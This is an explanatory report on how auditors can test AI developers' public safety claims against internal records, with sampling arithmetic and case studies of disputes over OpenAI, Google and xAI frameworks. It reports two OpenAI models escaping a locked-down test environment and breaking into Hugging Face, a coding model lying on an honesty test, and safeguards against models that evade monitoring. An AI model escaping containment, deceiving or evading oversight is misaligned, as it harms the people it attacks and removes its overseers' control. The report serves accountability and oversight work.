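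An audit also takes up staff time. Engineers sit for interviews, lawyers review what the company hands over, and managers negotiate the terms. Homewood and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate requests, involving lawyers early, holding a kick-off meeting, and doing an internal review first so that the company can fix problems before the external audit. An internal review would save time, but it would also let the company make the evidence look better. The auditor should therefore ask to see the internal review, including the problems it found and when the company fixed them.

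The fees are a weaker objection, at least in Illinois. For a company just above the state's revenue threshold, a $1 million audit would cost about 0.2 percent of annual revenue. Smaller developers that volunteer for a review would feel the expense more, because some costs stay the same however narrow the review is.

### What is lost when an auditor cannot copy records

The Illinois law allows bans on copying and note-taking. An auditor under such bans can still report simple findings, such as an email showing that the head of safety approved a release two days before launch. Conclusions that depend on many records are harder to reach. To check whether a company graded 400 test answers fairly, an auditor needs to mark the answers, sort them, and return to the doubtful ones. Without notes, the auditor would probably check fewer answers and rely more on the company's own totals.

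The auditor also loses the ability to notice later changes. If a risk assessment read in March has a different conclusion in June, only a copy or a careful note would prove it. A colleague at the audit firm cannot review the evidence behind a finding without visiting the company, and a biologist who might have spotted a flaw in the test may never see the evidence. Next year's auditor would have to start again from whatever the company had kept.

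The retention rules in Section 10 of the Illinois act cover the audit report and redacted passages, but do not mention the test transcripts, emails and logs that an auditor relied on. The section therefore does little to guarantee that this evidence will be kept.

Developers can address much of this while keeping sensitive material on their premises. The auditor's notes and copies could stay there for an agreed period, in an archive that only the auditor can open. The auditor could also take away a digital fingerprint of each important file, which is a short string of characters calculated from the file's contents. Nobody could reconstruct a long report from its fingerprint, but changing even one word of the report would produce a mismatch. Fingerprints would protect against undisclosed edits but not against deletion, and they would not help an outside expert who needed to read the file.

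If a developer refuses even these arrangements, the auditor can still report what the records appeared to contain, but anyone relying on the report would have to trust the auditor's memory as well as judgment.

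## How does an auditor test whether a public claim matches the internal evidence?

No law or agreement yet prescribes how to compare a developer's public claims with its records. The Illinois act names no auditing standards, and the White House accord sets no detailed technical standards, as the National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out. An auditor can still build a workable method from proposals for AI reviews and the rules of financial auditing.

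The auditor lists the claims in a public document, sorts them by kind, and matches each claim to a requirement in the safety framework. The auditor then decides what evidence would refute each claim, tests the claim, and rates any deviation.

### Listing and sorting the claims

The claim list is a numbered table with one row for each statement that a record could contradict. A single sentence often needs several rows. Suppose a system card says, "Before release, our safety team reviewed 31 evaluations and judged the risk to be low." The auditor would enter three claims, because the team might have reviewed the results after release, the number might be wrong, or the team might have reached a different judgement.

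*A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) counts a table or scorecard as a safety claim if it invites the reader to infer that a risk is under control. An auditor should write out that inference as a sentence. For example, a table with four green cells might become "The model is below the danger threshold in all four risk areas."

The auditor also needs to record the version of each document that the claim comes from. Samadi's background research had the wrong date for OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and relied on a superseded version of Google DeepMind's framework. Samadi found both mistakes by checking the original files.

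The auditor next sorts the claims into four kinds. A result reports something that happened, such as a test score or the number of serious incidents. A description of process explains how the company did something, such as who approved a release. A commitment is a promise about future conduct. A judgement is a conclusion based on weighing evidence, for example that the remaining risk is acceptable.

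Samadi instead sorts claims by subject into nine types, including capabilities, safeguards and governance. Samadi's method covers only public text, so these types suit a reader who has nothing else. The four kinds are more useful to an auditor with inside access, who needs to know which records to request.

Samadi also offers a test of whether a claim is specific enough to audit. A reader should be able to identify six things:

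- the subject of the claim
- the conditions under which it holds
- the threat it concerns
- the threshold or standard
- the evidence
- the decision that depends on it

If any of these is missing, the auditor should ask the developer to supply it in writing before testing starts. Otherwise the developer can choose the most convenient meaning once it knows what the auditor has found.

Samadi's scoring method rates public text from 0 to 4 in eight categories. OpenAI's promise to publish test results for major deployments gets a 3 for scope, because OpenAI partly decides for itself which deployments are major. These scores measure how well a company has documented a claim, so a false claim could get full marks.

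The auditor then matches each claim to a requirement in the framework. A claim with no matching requirement stays on the list if it concerns catastrophic risk, because the Illinois ban on misleading statements still covers it. The auditor will also find requirements that have no matching claim. For example, if the developer promises in its framework to summarize its security tests in every system card, and the card contains no summary, the auditor can identify the deviation without consulting internal files.

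### Three ways to make a framework checkable

A claim such as "we followed our safety framework" is only as testable as the framework. Homewood and colleagues describe three ways a reviewer can make a framework measurable.

The easiest method is to grade the developer against the commitments in its framework as written. The reviewer grades each commitment, such as "solicit internal and external feedback on the capabilities report", as pass or fail, or as compliant, partially compliant or noncompliant. Outsiders can follow the results easily because they can read the commitment behind each grade. But the wording may not determine the grade. If a developer emailed the report to one friendly professor the night before launch, one reviewer might pass the developer on that commitment and another might fail it.

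Alternatively, the company or a firm it hires can translate the framework into controls. It first works out what must be true for each commitment to hold, and then lists specific measures that should make it true. In one example from Homewood and colleagues, the objective is to keep a safety case (a structured argument that a model is safe enough) accurate after release. They list five sample controls:

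- two team members who monitor the safety case
- an escalation procedure for the on-call engineer
- a system for sorting user feedback
- a quarterly review of the threats
- a meeting about the safety case after each release

The reviewer tests a random set of controls for each objective and records whether the company has implemented them. It is much easier to agree on whether a quarterly review took place than on whether a company took "appropriate steps". The drawbacks are that controls take resources to design, need revising between reviews, and may be too rigid to suit a new risk.

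All five controls could be in place while the safety case is badly out of date, perhaps because the monitors read it every week but missed a new method of attack. The auditor should therefore also test the objective directly, by choosing several facts in the safety case and checking that they are still true. The company might also write controls that are weaker than its public promise. Under the Illinois act it must comply with the framework itself, so the auditor needs to check that the controls together fulfil what the company promised.

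The remaining option is to rate the maturity of each process on a five-level scale. Homewood and colleagues apply this scale to a commitment to forecast when models will reach dangerous capabilities. At level 1, the company does little or no forecasting. At level 3, it forecasts consistently and uses the forecasts in management decisions. At level 5, its forecasts are consistently as accurate as those of the best human forecasters. The company sets a target for each process, often level 3, and complies if it reaches the target.

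Rating a process's maturity encourages steady improvement, and a reviewer can do it even when the process is complex or poorly defined. But it is expensive, and companies in other industries rarely use it to check compliance. It is also a poor fit for testing a system card, because a maturity rating describes how well a process usually runs, while a claim in the card is about what happened with one model.

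Homewood and colleagues suggest using the framework as written for a minimalist review and controls for the two more demanding reviews. None of the three uses maturity ratings. An auditor testing claims can reasonably combine the two approaches, using the original wording for dates and numerical thresholds and controls for looser promises about process.

Some commitments will still be too vague to test, and the reviewer may have to report that compliance can't be determined. The reviewer can also list the commitments that the company should define better next time. One fix that Homewood and colleagues propose is to replace optional wording with a condition. For example, a company would name the circumstances in which it must consult outside experts, instead of writing that it "may" consult them.

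### Choosing evidence that would refute the claim

For each claim, the auditor chooses a record that could disprove it. The invented examples below cover the four kinds of claim.

| Claim | Kind | Framework requirement | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The model scored 31 percent on our biological-weapons test, below our threshold of 50 percent." | Result | Test each model against the threshold before release | Raw answers that give a different score; a test plan with a lower threshold |
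| "The safety team reviewed every result before approving the release." | Description of process | Review all assessments before deployment | An approval dated before the last test finished |
| "We will repeat the biological test every three months." | Commitment | Monitor capabilities after release | A test log with no entry on a due date |
| "We judge the remaining risk to be low." | Judgement | Write a risk assessment | An internal assessment with a different conclusion; proof that its writers had not seen an important result |

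An auditor can test whether the developer kept a commitment only once it falls due. If the developer published this card in May with a three-month deadline for repeating the test, then before August the auditor can check only whether someone has been assigned to repeat it and has the resources to do so.

The auditor should write down what would refute the claim before looking at the evidence. Brundage and colleagues recommend this practice, called pre-registration, for evaluations, with the questions, measures and success criteria specified before anyone knows the results. Without it, an auditor who discovers that managers approved a release one hour before the last test finished might decide that an hour is too little to refute a claim that testing was complete before approval.

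Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be free to change their methods and scope when they find something unexpected. An auditor can meet both aims by dating each change to the plan and recording the reason.

To check a test score, the auditor can rescore the raw answers, which would catch grading and arithmetic mistakes. Running the test again takes longer but can also reveal conditions that the developer did not mention, such as a time limit that cut the model's answers short. The new score will rarely match the published one exactly. On a test of 400 questions, chance alone can move a score of 31 percent by two or three points, so the auditor should decide in advance how large a difference matters.

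### Testing in both directions

These tests trace public claims to internal records. They can reveal false statements but not omissions, because a result that the developer left out of the system card is not on the claim list.

Financial auditors have the same problem. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the standard on audit sampling for US public companies, explains that an auditor cannot find missing items by sampling the ones a company recorded. To look for unrecorded sales, the auditor can start with shipping documents and check whether each shipment appears in the accounts.

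The auditor can start with internal records that predate any decision about what to publish, such as logs of evaluation runs, incident tickets, outside testers' invoices and committee minutes. Gomez and colleagues suggest searching board and risk committee minutes for any release that went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns. If the auditor finds one, the next step is to check how the developer described that release to the public.

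Most internal records don't belong in a system card, so omitting one is not automatically a fault. The auditor has to determine whether the law or the framework required the developer to include the item, and whether omitting it would change a reasonable reader's conclusion.

The auditor must also consider where the starting list came from. If the communications team supplies a list of "evaluations for the system card", it will match the card even if the card omits evaluations that were run. The auditor can check a list for completeness by picking some evaluation runs from the computing logs and seeing whether they are on it.

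An auditor who starts from records will find tests that the developer ran but did not report. Records won't show which other tests the developer should have run, so finding those gaps takes expert knowledge of what good testing would include. For example, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI has arranged for Transluce, one of four outside evaluators, to look for what is missing from OpenAI's post-training tests of whether its models behave as intended.

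### A system card with 200 claims

In a hypothetical example, a developer publishes a system card in May and an auditor examines it in December. The auditor lists 200 claims: 90 results, 65 descriptions of process, 20 commitments and 25 judgements. If each claim takes half a working day to test, testing them all would take 100 working days.

The auditor uses a random number generator to choose 60 of the 200 claims, so each claim has the same chance of being chosen. None of the 60 is false. That is encouraging, but some of the other 140 could still be false.

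To see how many, imagine that nine of the 200 claims are wrong. The sample leaves out 140 claims, so the chance that it misses the first wrong claim is 140 in 200. If it does, 139 of the other 199 claims are outside the sample, and the chance that it also misses the second is 139 in 199. Continuing for all nine gives:

140/200 × 139/199 × 138/198 × 137/197 × 136/196 × 135/195 × 134/194 × 133/193 × 132/192 ≈ 0.037

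A sample with no errors would therefore occur about 3.7 percent of the time. If only eight claims were wrong, the last fraction would drop out and the probability would be about 5.4 percent. An auditor who finds no errors and accepts a 5 percent risk of being mistaken can rule out nine or more wrong claims, but not eight.

| Wrong claims among the 200 | Chance that a random sample of 60 contains none of them |
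|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 3 | 34% |
| 5 | 16% |
| 8 | 5.4% |
| 9 | 3.7% |
| 10 | 2.6% |

In a similar example from the PCAOB standard, an auditor who will tolerate a 5 percent rate of deviations from a control, and finds none in 60 items, may conclude that the risk that the true rate exceeds 5 percent is acceptably low. If the auditor finds two or more deviations, they may conclude that the risk is too high. The standard leaves these decisions to professional judgment.

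The calculation holds only if the auditor, not the developer, chooses the claims at random. It also assumes that the auditor will recognize a false claim after seeing the evidence. Replacing a claim that has no records with one that is easier to check would make the results look better than they are. When auditors test controls under the PCAOB standard, they should ordinarily count an item they cannot examine as a deviation. A cautious auditor would apply the same rule to claims with no records.

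Even a valid sample can miss a serious false claim. If exactly one of the 200 claims is false, the auditor has a 70 percent chance of missing it, and that claim might be the one about biological weapons. The seriousness of a 4 percent error rate depends on which claims are false. It would be harmless if every mistake concerned the languages the model supports, but alarming if even one concerned whether the model had crossed a danger threshold. The rate also depends on how many trivial facts the developer includes, since these are easy to get right.

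Under the PCAOB standard, auditors should individually examine any item for which they cannot justify the risk of sampling, such as one that could be large enough to matter by itself. In a system card, the decisive claims that need this treatment include comparisons with danger thresholds, statements that important safeguards are working, and accounts of who approved the release. The auditor should choose these claims before testing begins.

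Here the auditor has identified 20 decisive claims. A random sample of 60 would include six of them on average, and this one did. The auditor tests the other 14. Eleven hold up, including the biological score of 31 percent, which matches the auditor's own count of the raw answers. The other three raise problems:

- The developer claims that it ran every dangerous-capability test on the released model, but it ran the biological test on an earlier version.
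- It claims to have fixed all 12 weaknesses that outside testers found, but the auditor can still exploit some of them.
- It describes the remaining risk as low, but nobody can produce a record of how the company reached that judgement.

The auditor then checks whether the card leaves out any evaluations in the internal records. The card reports 31 evaluations, but the developer's internal list, which the auditor has checked against the computing logs, contains 40. All 31 are on the list, so the auditor needs an explanation for the other nine.

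Four of the nine runs were trials of tests that the developer reported in their final form. Two measured translation quality, which is unrelated to catastrophic risk. One crashed without producing a score. The eighth was a cyberattack test run by a contractor, and the model scored well below the threshold. In the ninth, staff gave the model access to biological design software and repeated the biological-weapons test. It scored 54 percent, above the threshold of 50.

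The claim that the model scored 31 percent passed the first test because the number was accurate. The auditor found the higher score only by starting from the internal list.

### When the records do not settle the question

**The tested version may differ from the released one.** Developers often keep training a model after they begin testing it. Gomez and colleagues suggest checking cryptographically that the company deployed the same checkpoint (a version saved during training) that it evaluated. Comparing digital fingerprints can show whether the two versions match, but not whether a difference matters.

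The auditor can read the change log to see what changed between the two versions, then repeat the most important tests on the released model. If the auditor can reach that model only through the service customers use, statistical patterns in its answers may help identify it. Brundage and colleagues propose developing such "signatures".

In the invented card example, the auditor repeats the biological test without the design software, and the released model scores 33 percent. The difference from 31 percent could easily be chance. The developer's statement about testing the released model was still false, but the error did not hide a more dangerous result on that test. A score of 52 percent would have been far more serious.

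**The developer reinterprets a threshold after seeing the results.** When the auditor asks about the score of 54 percent, the developer replies that its threshold applies only to the model without outside software. That may be true, so the auditor looks for the earliest record of the rule. A test plan from March that excludes outside software would support the developer. If the rule first appears in a message sent two days after the high score, the developer changed the standard once it knew the result.

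Homewood and colleagues warn that thresholds in some frameworks change through an unspecified process, which makes it hard to tell whether a model crossed one. OpenAI described the thresholds in its first Preparedness Framework as "speculative" and expected to keep refining them.

Changing a threshold can be justified, since the original may have been badly designed. Deciding which version is better belongs in an adequacy review. For a compliance finding, the auditor can report the result under both interpretations, the date of the change, and whether the developer disclosed it. In this case, the model stays below the threshold under the new interpretation and crosses it under the old one, and the system card does not disclose the choice.

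A public statement can be true but misleading, so the auditor can write down what a reasonable reader would conclude from it and then test that conclusion. Most readers of "The model scored 31 percent, below our threshold of 50 percent" would infer that the developer had no higher score on the same test. The developer did have a higher score, so the statement was misleading even though it was accurate. If the developer had reported both scores and explained why it relied on the lower one, readers could have judged the explanation themselves.

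The claim about the 12 weaknesses is misleading in another way. The testers found 12 prompts that got around the model's safeguards, and the developer blocked them all. Gomez and colleagues recommend checking whether a company has addressed the root cause of a weakness and not just the specific prompt, so the auditor rewords the 12 prompts and finds that five still work. An engineer might say that the developer had fixed everything on the testers' list, but a customer would reasonably have understood the claim to mean that the weaknesses were gone.

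A test can also be too narrow to support the conclusion a developer draws from it. A multiple-choice quiz on biology might show that a model lacks some factual knowledge, but not that it would be useless to someone planning an attack. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check that an evaluation measures what it claims to measure and reflects how people will use the model. For a claim about safeguards, that includes testing them against determined attackers.

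If a developer states that the remaining risk is low, but nobody can find a memo, meeting note or email that explains why, the auditor cannot call the judgement false on that basis. The people responsible may have thought about it carefully and written nothing down.

If the framework requires a written assessment, not having one is a deviation, whatever the true level of risk. If the framework has no such requirement, the auditor can separately interview the people involved and ask what evidence they had at the time. Consistent answers would give the claim some support. A memo written after the auditor's request would give the claim very little support, because it explains what the company thinks now.

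The reason a record is missing also matters. Under the PCAOB standard, auditors who cannot examine an item in an account should consider whether the reason casts doubt on the integrity of managers or employees. A team that never keeps minutes has a weak process, but if minutes are missing only for the meeting about the release, the auditor should ask why.

### Rating the deviations

An auditor can rate each claim's deviation from the internal evidence as none, minor, material, or undetermined. A deviation is material if it would change what a reasonable reader concludes. The auditor should consider which claim was wrong, how far it was from the truth, and whether the mistake made the model look safer.

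On the invented card, the withheld score of 54 percent is material because it would have changed readers' view of the biological risk. The claim about the 12 weaknesses is also material. The false statement about which version the developer tested is probably minor, since the new test produced nearly the same score. It could become material if the framework expressly required testing the released version and the developer had also skipped this for other models. The judgement that the risk is low is undetermined, but if the framework required a written assessment, the lack of one is a separate deviation.

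The cause of a mismatch should affect what the auditor does next. Under the PCAOB standard, auditors should consider whether a deviation was deliberate or came from carelessness or misunderstanding, and a deliberate one ordinarily requires a broader look at the implications. Suppose a message shows that a manager removed the score of 54 percent to avoid delaying the launch. The auditor should examine more of that manager's work and reconsider any evidence that came through the manager. That includes the evidence behind the 60 claims in the sample, because the calculation did not allow for altered records.

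Gomez and colleagues provide a useful format for writing up each finding, with a risk rating, a description of the problem, its effect, a recommendation, management's response, and the person responsible for the fix. For the withheld score, the auditor might recommend that the developer correct the card and have someone outside the launch team compare future cards with the full list of evaluations.

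Before the findings become final, the developer should have a chance to correct factual mistakes and supply missing context, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. For example, it might show that it had published the contractor's cyberattack test in a separate report, and the auditor would then remove that test from the list of omissions. If the developer objects to the material rating for the biological score, the auditor should consider the argument but decide independently. Brundage and colleagues suggest arbitration for disputes that remain. They also want the audit record to include, where appropriate, the company's objections and the auditor's answers.

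## What has been found by comparing public documents alone?

Outsiders can compare a developer's system card with the safety framework it should follow, but they cannot rescore the developer's raw test answers or read its approval emails. Watchdog groups and researchers have made this comparison for several models released since 2025 and found missing documents and apparent breaches. The companies usually replied that the rule in question did not apply, and outsiders could not see the records the reply was based on.

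### GPT-5.3-Codex and the disputed safeguards

OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model the company treated as having High cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but took the precaution because it could not rule this out.

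The dispute is about what a High rating requires. A table in the framework lists the risks at each capability level in one column and the safeguards in the next. In the safeguards column for High cybersecurity, OpenAI commits to "require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment, with no further condition. These safeguards protect against a model that deceives or works against its developer, rather than a person who misuses the model.

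In the risk column, however, OpenAI explains that a model able to get around sandboxes and monitoring could undermine the company's control of all other risks "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. It defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough for something like a cyberattack.

OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only for a model with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, and that it had no evidence GPT-5.3-Codex was that autonomous. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and had to rely on substitutes.

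OpenAI was monitoring internal use of the model, but not in real time. It said this monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group uses these reports to judge whether protections are sufficient. If the framework did require misalignment safeguards, OpenAI had nearly admitted that it lacked them.

The Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety commitments, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, which requires the company to follow its published framework. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the group also argued that OpenAI could not be sure its new model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for autonomous work. The group added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before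 the release.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. A spokesperson said the model had completed the full testing and governance process and "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" in the substitute tests. Internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed that judgment.

Other readers mostly sided with the Midas Project. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Mowshowitz (2026), in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, agreed, and reported that the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler had also found the company's explanations unconvincing. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a LessWrong post, was written before the dispute, when the framework came out in April 2025. It lists misalignment safeguards among the consequences of a High cyber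 rating, but qualifies this with "probably".

The critics' reading fits the text better. The safeguards column sets out what OpenAI must do, and its cybersecurity entry does not mention autonomy. A separate table in the framework already calls for a misalignment safeguards report when a model has long-range autonomy and a High rating in any category. If the cybersecurity entry covered only models with both, it would add very little.

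Even so, the stricter reading does not by itself prove a breach. The framework lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the claims that could show adequate protection against a misaligned model. OpenAI could in principle have met the requirement by making that case in a Safeguards Report and persuading the Safety Advisory Group.

The public evidence for such a case is mixed. OpenAI reported in the system card that the model solved 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, up from eight for GPT-5.2-Codex, and that its behavior suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. But a near-final version finished none of the multi-stage attack scenarios that the security firm Irregular gave it, and Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes persistent weaknesses in long-horizon planning.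 These results fit the claim that long-range autonomy was unproven, but not that OpenAI had ruled it out.

Mowshowitz argues that this difference matters even on OpenAI's own reading. The company treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, so he thinks it should have treated autonomy the same way. This is a good argument for caution, but a weaker argument that OpenAI broke its rules, because the company had not yet set a testable threshold for long-range autonomy.

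An auditor could settle much of the dispute from records that OpenAI promises in the framework to keep, including the reports that go to the Safety Advisory Group and the group's decisions and reasoning. The file for this launch should show whether the group considered misalignment safeguards, and whether it required both conditions from the start or adopted that reading only after someone noticed the problem. Usage logs would show whether internal deployment was "large-scale", and drafts of the framework from early 2025 might show what its writers meant.

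If those drafts supported OpenAI, the auditor would still have to choose between what the company intended and what it published. The published wording should count for more, since people outside the company could rely only on that. But as Gallagher points out in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, no independent body can resolve such a dispute before a model ships.

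California's Attorney General could resolve it afterwards by suing. In February, the office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

### The same framework after the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a locked-down test environment and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. By OpenAI's account, one was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had just launched, and the other was a stronger model that it had not yet released. The incident reopened the February dispute, according to *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026). The models had reportedly worked on their own for days, and OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said that the model behind the attack clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were.

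If Johnston is right about the model's autonomy, the argument over "in conjunction with" no longer helps OpenAI, because on either reading a model with both capabilities needs misalignment safeguards if the company deploys it internally on a large scale. The decisive record would be a Safeguards Report that covers misalignment and is dated before that deployment began. An auditor could quickly check whether one exists.

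The incident also raised a new dispute over Critical, the framework's highest cyber level. OpenAI promises to halt further development of a model that reaches this level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. A model meets the definition if it can find and build working exploits for previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened, critical systems without human intervention. It also meets the definition if it can devise and carry out a new attack strategy against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

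Johnston thought that the models were at Critical on a plain reading, but the words "all severity levels" left him some doubt, because the attack might not have used the most serious kind of flaw, which gives an intruder control of a computer's operating system. This doubt affects only the first definition. The second depends on whether Hugging Face was a hardened target and whether the strategy was new. An auditor could establish what the models did from test transcripts and logs of the attack, but the framework sets no standard for how well defended a "hardened" target has to be.

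OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about whether the models met the Critical standard. It said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report. Nolan mentions the February allegation but reports no enforcement action over it, though an investigation could have been under way in private.

Nolan reported in February that a California law, SB 53, had made OpenAI's safety commitments binding, but in July described the Preparedness Framework as voluntary. Both descriptions could be right. By July, OpenAI had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for regulators, so it is less clear which document SB 53 obliges the company to follow. Anyone bringing a new complaint would first have to establish which one it is.

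### Gemini 3 Deep Think

Deep Think is a mode in which Google's Gemini models spend longer reasoning about a question. Google released an updated version on February 12, 2026. Gallagher reports that it scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's Frontier Safety Framework calls for evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

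The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group followed up, Google added that further safety evaluations had cleared the model for release.

The following week, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers from the timing that the updated Deep Think had been running on this new model all along. If so, people used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google pointed to the evaluation of its predecessor. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, the same group that accused OpenAI. Mowshowitz, writing independently, criticized Google for releasing Deep Think without any discussion of safety.

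A rise of more than 50 percentage points is a material increase in any ordinary sense. But the comparison is between a standard model and a mode that reasons for longer, so extra computing time may explain some of the gain. A higher score on abstract puzzles is also weak evidence of whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

The commitment Gallagher quotes is to conduct evaluations and does not mention publishing them. If Google ran the further evaluations before the launch, it may have kept its promise without telling anyone. The problem would then be Google's first answer, which implied that the old evaluations were enough.

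Two internal records would settle the facts. A digital fingerprint of the model that answered Deep Think requests between February 12 and 19 would show whether it matched Gemini 3 Pro or Gemini 3.1 Pro. If it matched 3.1 Pro, the spokesperson's first answer was false under any reading of the framework. Dated logs of the further evaluations would show whether Google ran them before the launch and on which version.

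If it instead matched Gemini 3 Pro, the auditor would need agreement on what counts as an update, because Google could argue that a better reasoning mode on an unchanged model is not one. The auditor would also need to know which tests count toward a "material increase in performance".

### Two releases from xAI

xAI's August 2025 framework set a numerical limit, which makes compliance easier to check. According to Gallagher, xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that had lied 71.9 percent of the time on the test. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

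Public documents are enough to show that the score of 71.9 exceeds the limit of 50. It is less clear whether the limit covered coding models, but a framework that sets a limit for models in general should cover them unless it makes an exception. Gallagher adds that the risk of losing control is arguably greater for models that act on their own, as coding models often do. The launch approval would show whether xAI had decided on the exception before it saw the score, but not whether the exception was a fair reading of the rule.

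xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49 percent. That was within the limit, but such a close result gives an auditor good reason to request every MASK run on the model, in case other runs came out above 50.

In an earlier case, xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). A missing card is one of the few lapses that outsiders can establish almost entirely by themselves. But without the evaluation logs, they cannot tell whether the company tested the model and kept the results private or never ran the tests.

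It is harder to say which rules applied. In July 2025, xAI had published only a draft framework, which Gallagher describes as mostly placeholders. The draft did contain specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded them, as Stelling and colleagues note. xAI removed those thresholds from the final version in August, so Grok 4 broke a published limit only if the draft was binding. An auditor could not determine from internal records whether a company must keep promises it labeled a draft, although emails might show whether staff treated them as rules.

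### Scoring the frameworks

Each of these disputes began with one release. Stelling and colleagues, working at the research organization SaferAI, instead compared the frameworks of 12 companies with each other and with an outside standard. They published the results in December 2025 and have since revised the text.

The assessment used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, covering how a company identifies risks, analyzes them, treats them, and governs the process. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept, perhaps as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. For each criterion, a company could score from 0 percent, if its framework did not mention the subject, to 100 percent. Firm commitments scored higher than optional "may" wording. One researcher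 initially scored three of the groups and another scored governance, then two more checked the results for consistency.

Anthropic came first with 34 percent and OpenAI second with 33 percent. The median was 18 percent, and Cohere came last with 8 percent. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 frameworks would score 54 percent, so companies could close much of the gap without new research. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24 percent.

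These scores measure what companies promised in writing. The researchers read only the frameworks, not system cards or internal practices, so a company with strong unwritten practices would score too low and one that ignored its promises would score too high. They also assessed whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good, so a company could earn marks for a danger threshold set far too high to be useful.

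A good score may even make accusations more likely. OpenAI had one of the two highest-scoring frameworks. Critics could accuse it over GPT-5.3-Codex because it had made a fairly specific promise and then disclosed in the system card how it interpreted that promise. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI broke the rule, but still worries that SB 53 punishes a company for making good commitments and being honest about not meeting them. A developer with a vaguer framework would have been harder to accuse. An auditor would therefore most often have to report that compliance is impossible to determine where scores are low.

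### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index covers conduct as well as written policy. Its indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute collected evidence until June 3, 2026, and five of the nine companies answered its survey. Expert reviewers graded each company in each domain and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades and kept individual reviewers' grades confidential.

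Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, equivalent to 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4.0. OpenAI followed with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all failed, with Mistral last at 0.33. Five companies appear in both studies:

| Company | Framework score, Stelling and colleagues | Safety frameworks grade, index | Overall grade, index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
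| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |

The rankings are similar, but this is only limited confirmation because the two studies assess much the same things. The index uses the same four headings for its safety frameworks domain as Stelling and colleagues. The studies also cover different periods, since Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company had replaced by the time the index closed.

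The index comes closer than the framework scores to showing what companies do. In the risk assessment domain, reviewers graded the tests companies had carried out and disregarded stated commitments. They found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but thought the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. They made this comparison of written policy and conduct using only information available to outsiders.

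The grades do not show whether a company followed its own framework, because reviewers used absolute standards. A company could fail despite keeping every promise in a weak framework, or earn a C despite breaking a promise in a strong one. The companies themselves supplied the survey answers. One of the seven reviewers founded Encode, whose general counsel has publicly accused OpenAI of failing to follow its framework, so the index and that criticism are not fully independent.

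One of the index's recommendations to OpenAI is to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use "rather than after", which is the issue at the center of the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. An auditor could check the order for any model by comparing the date of the risk evaluation with access logs showing when most staff began using the model.

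## What have reviewers with inside access examined so far?

Several AI developers have let outside reviewers read unredacted risk reports, internal test results and records of what their models did. METR has done most of these reviews. Most of the published reviews assess a company's argument that its risks are low. No developer appears to have published a review in which an outsider checked its safety framework and system cards against the developer's own records, as the Illinois audit will require.

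### The promised compliance reviews

Anthropic and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, have promised regular outside checks on whether they follow their own frameworks. Anthropic's promise appeared in earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy and remains in the current one, still limited to procedural compliance. G42 promised yearly external audits in its 2025 framework, which it may have revised since.

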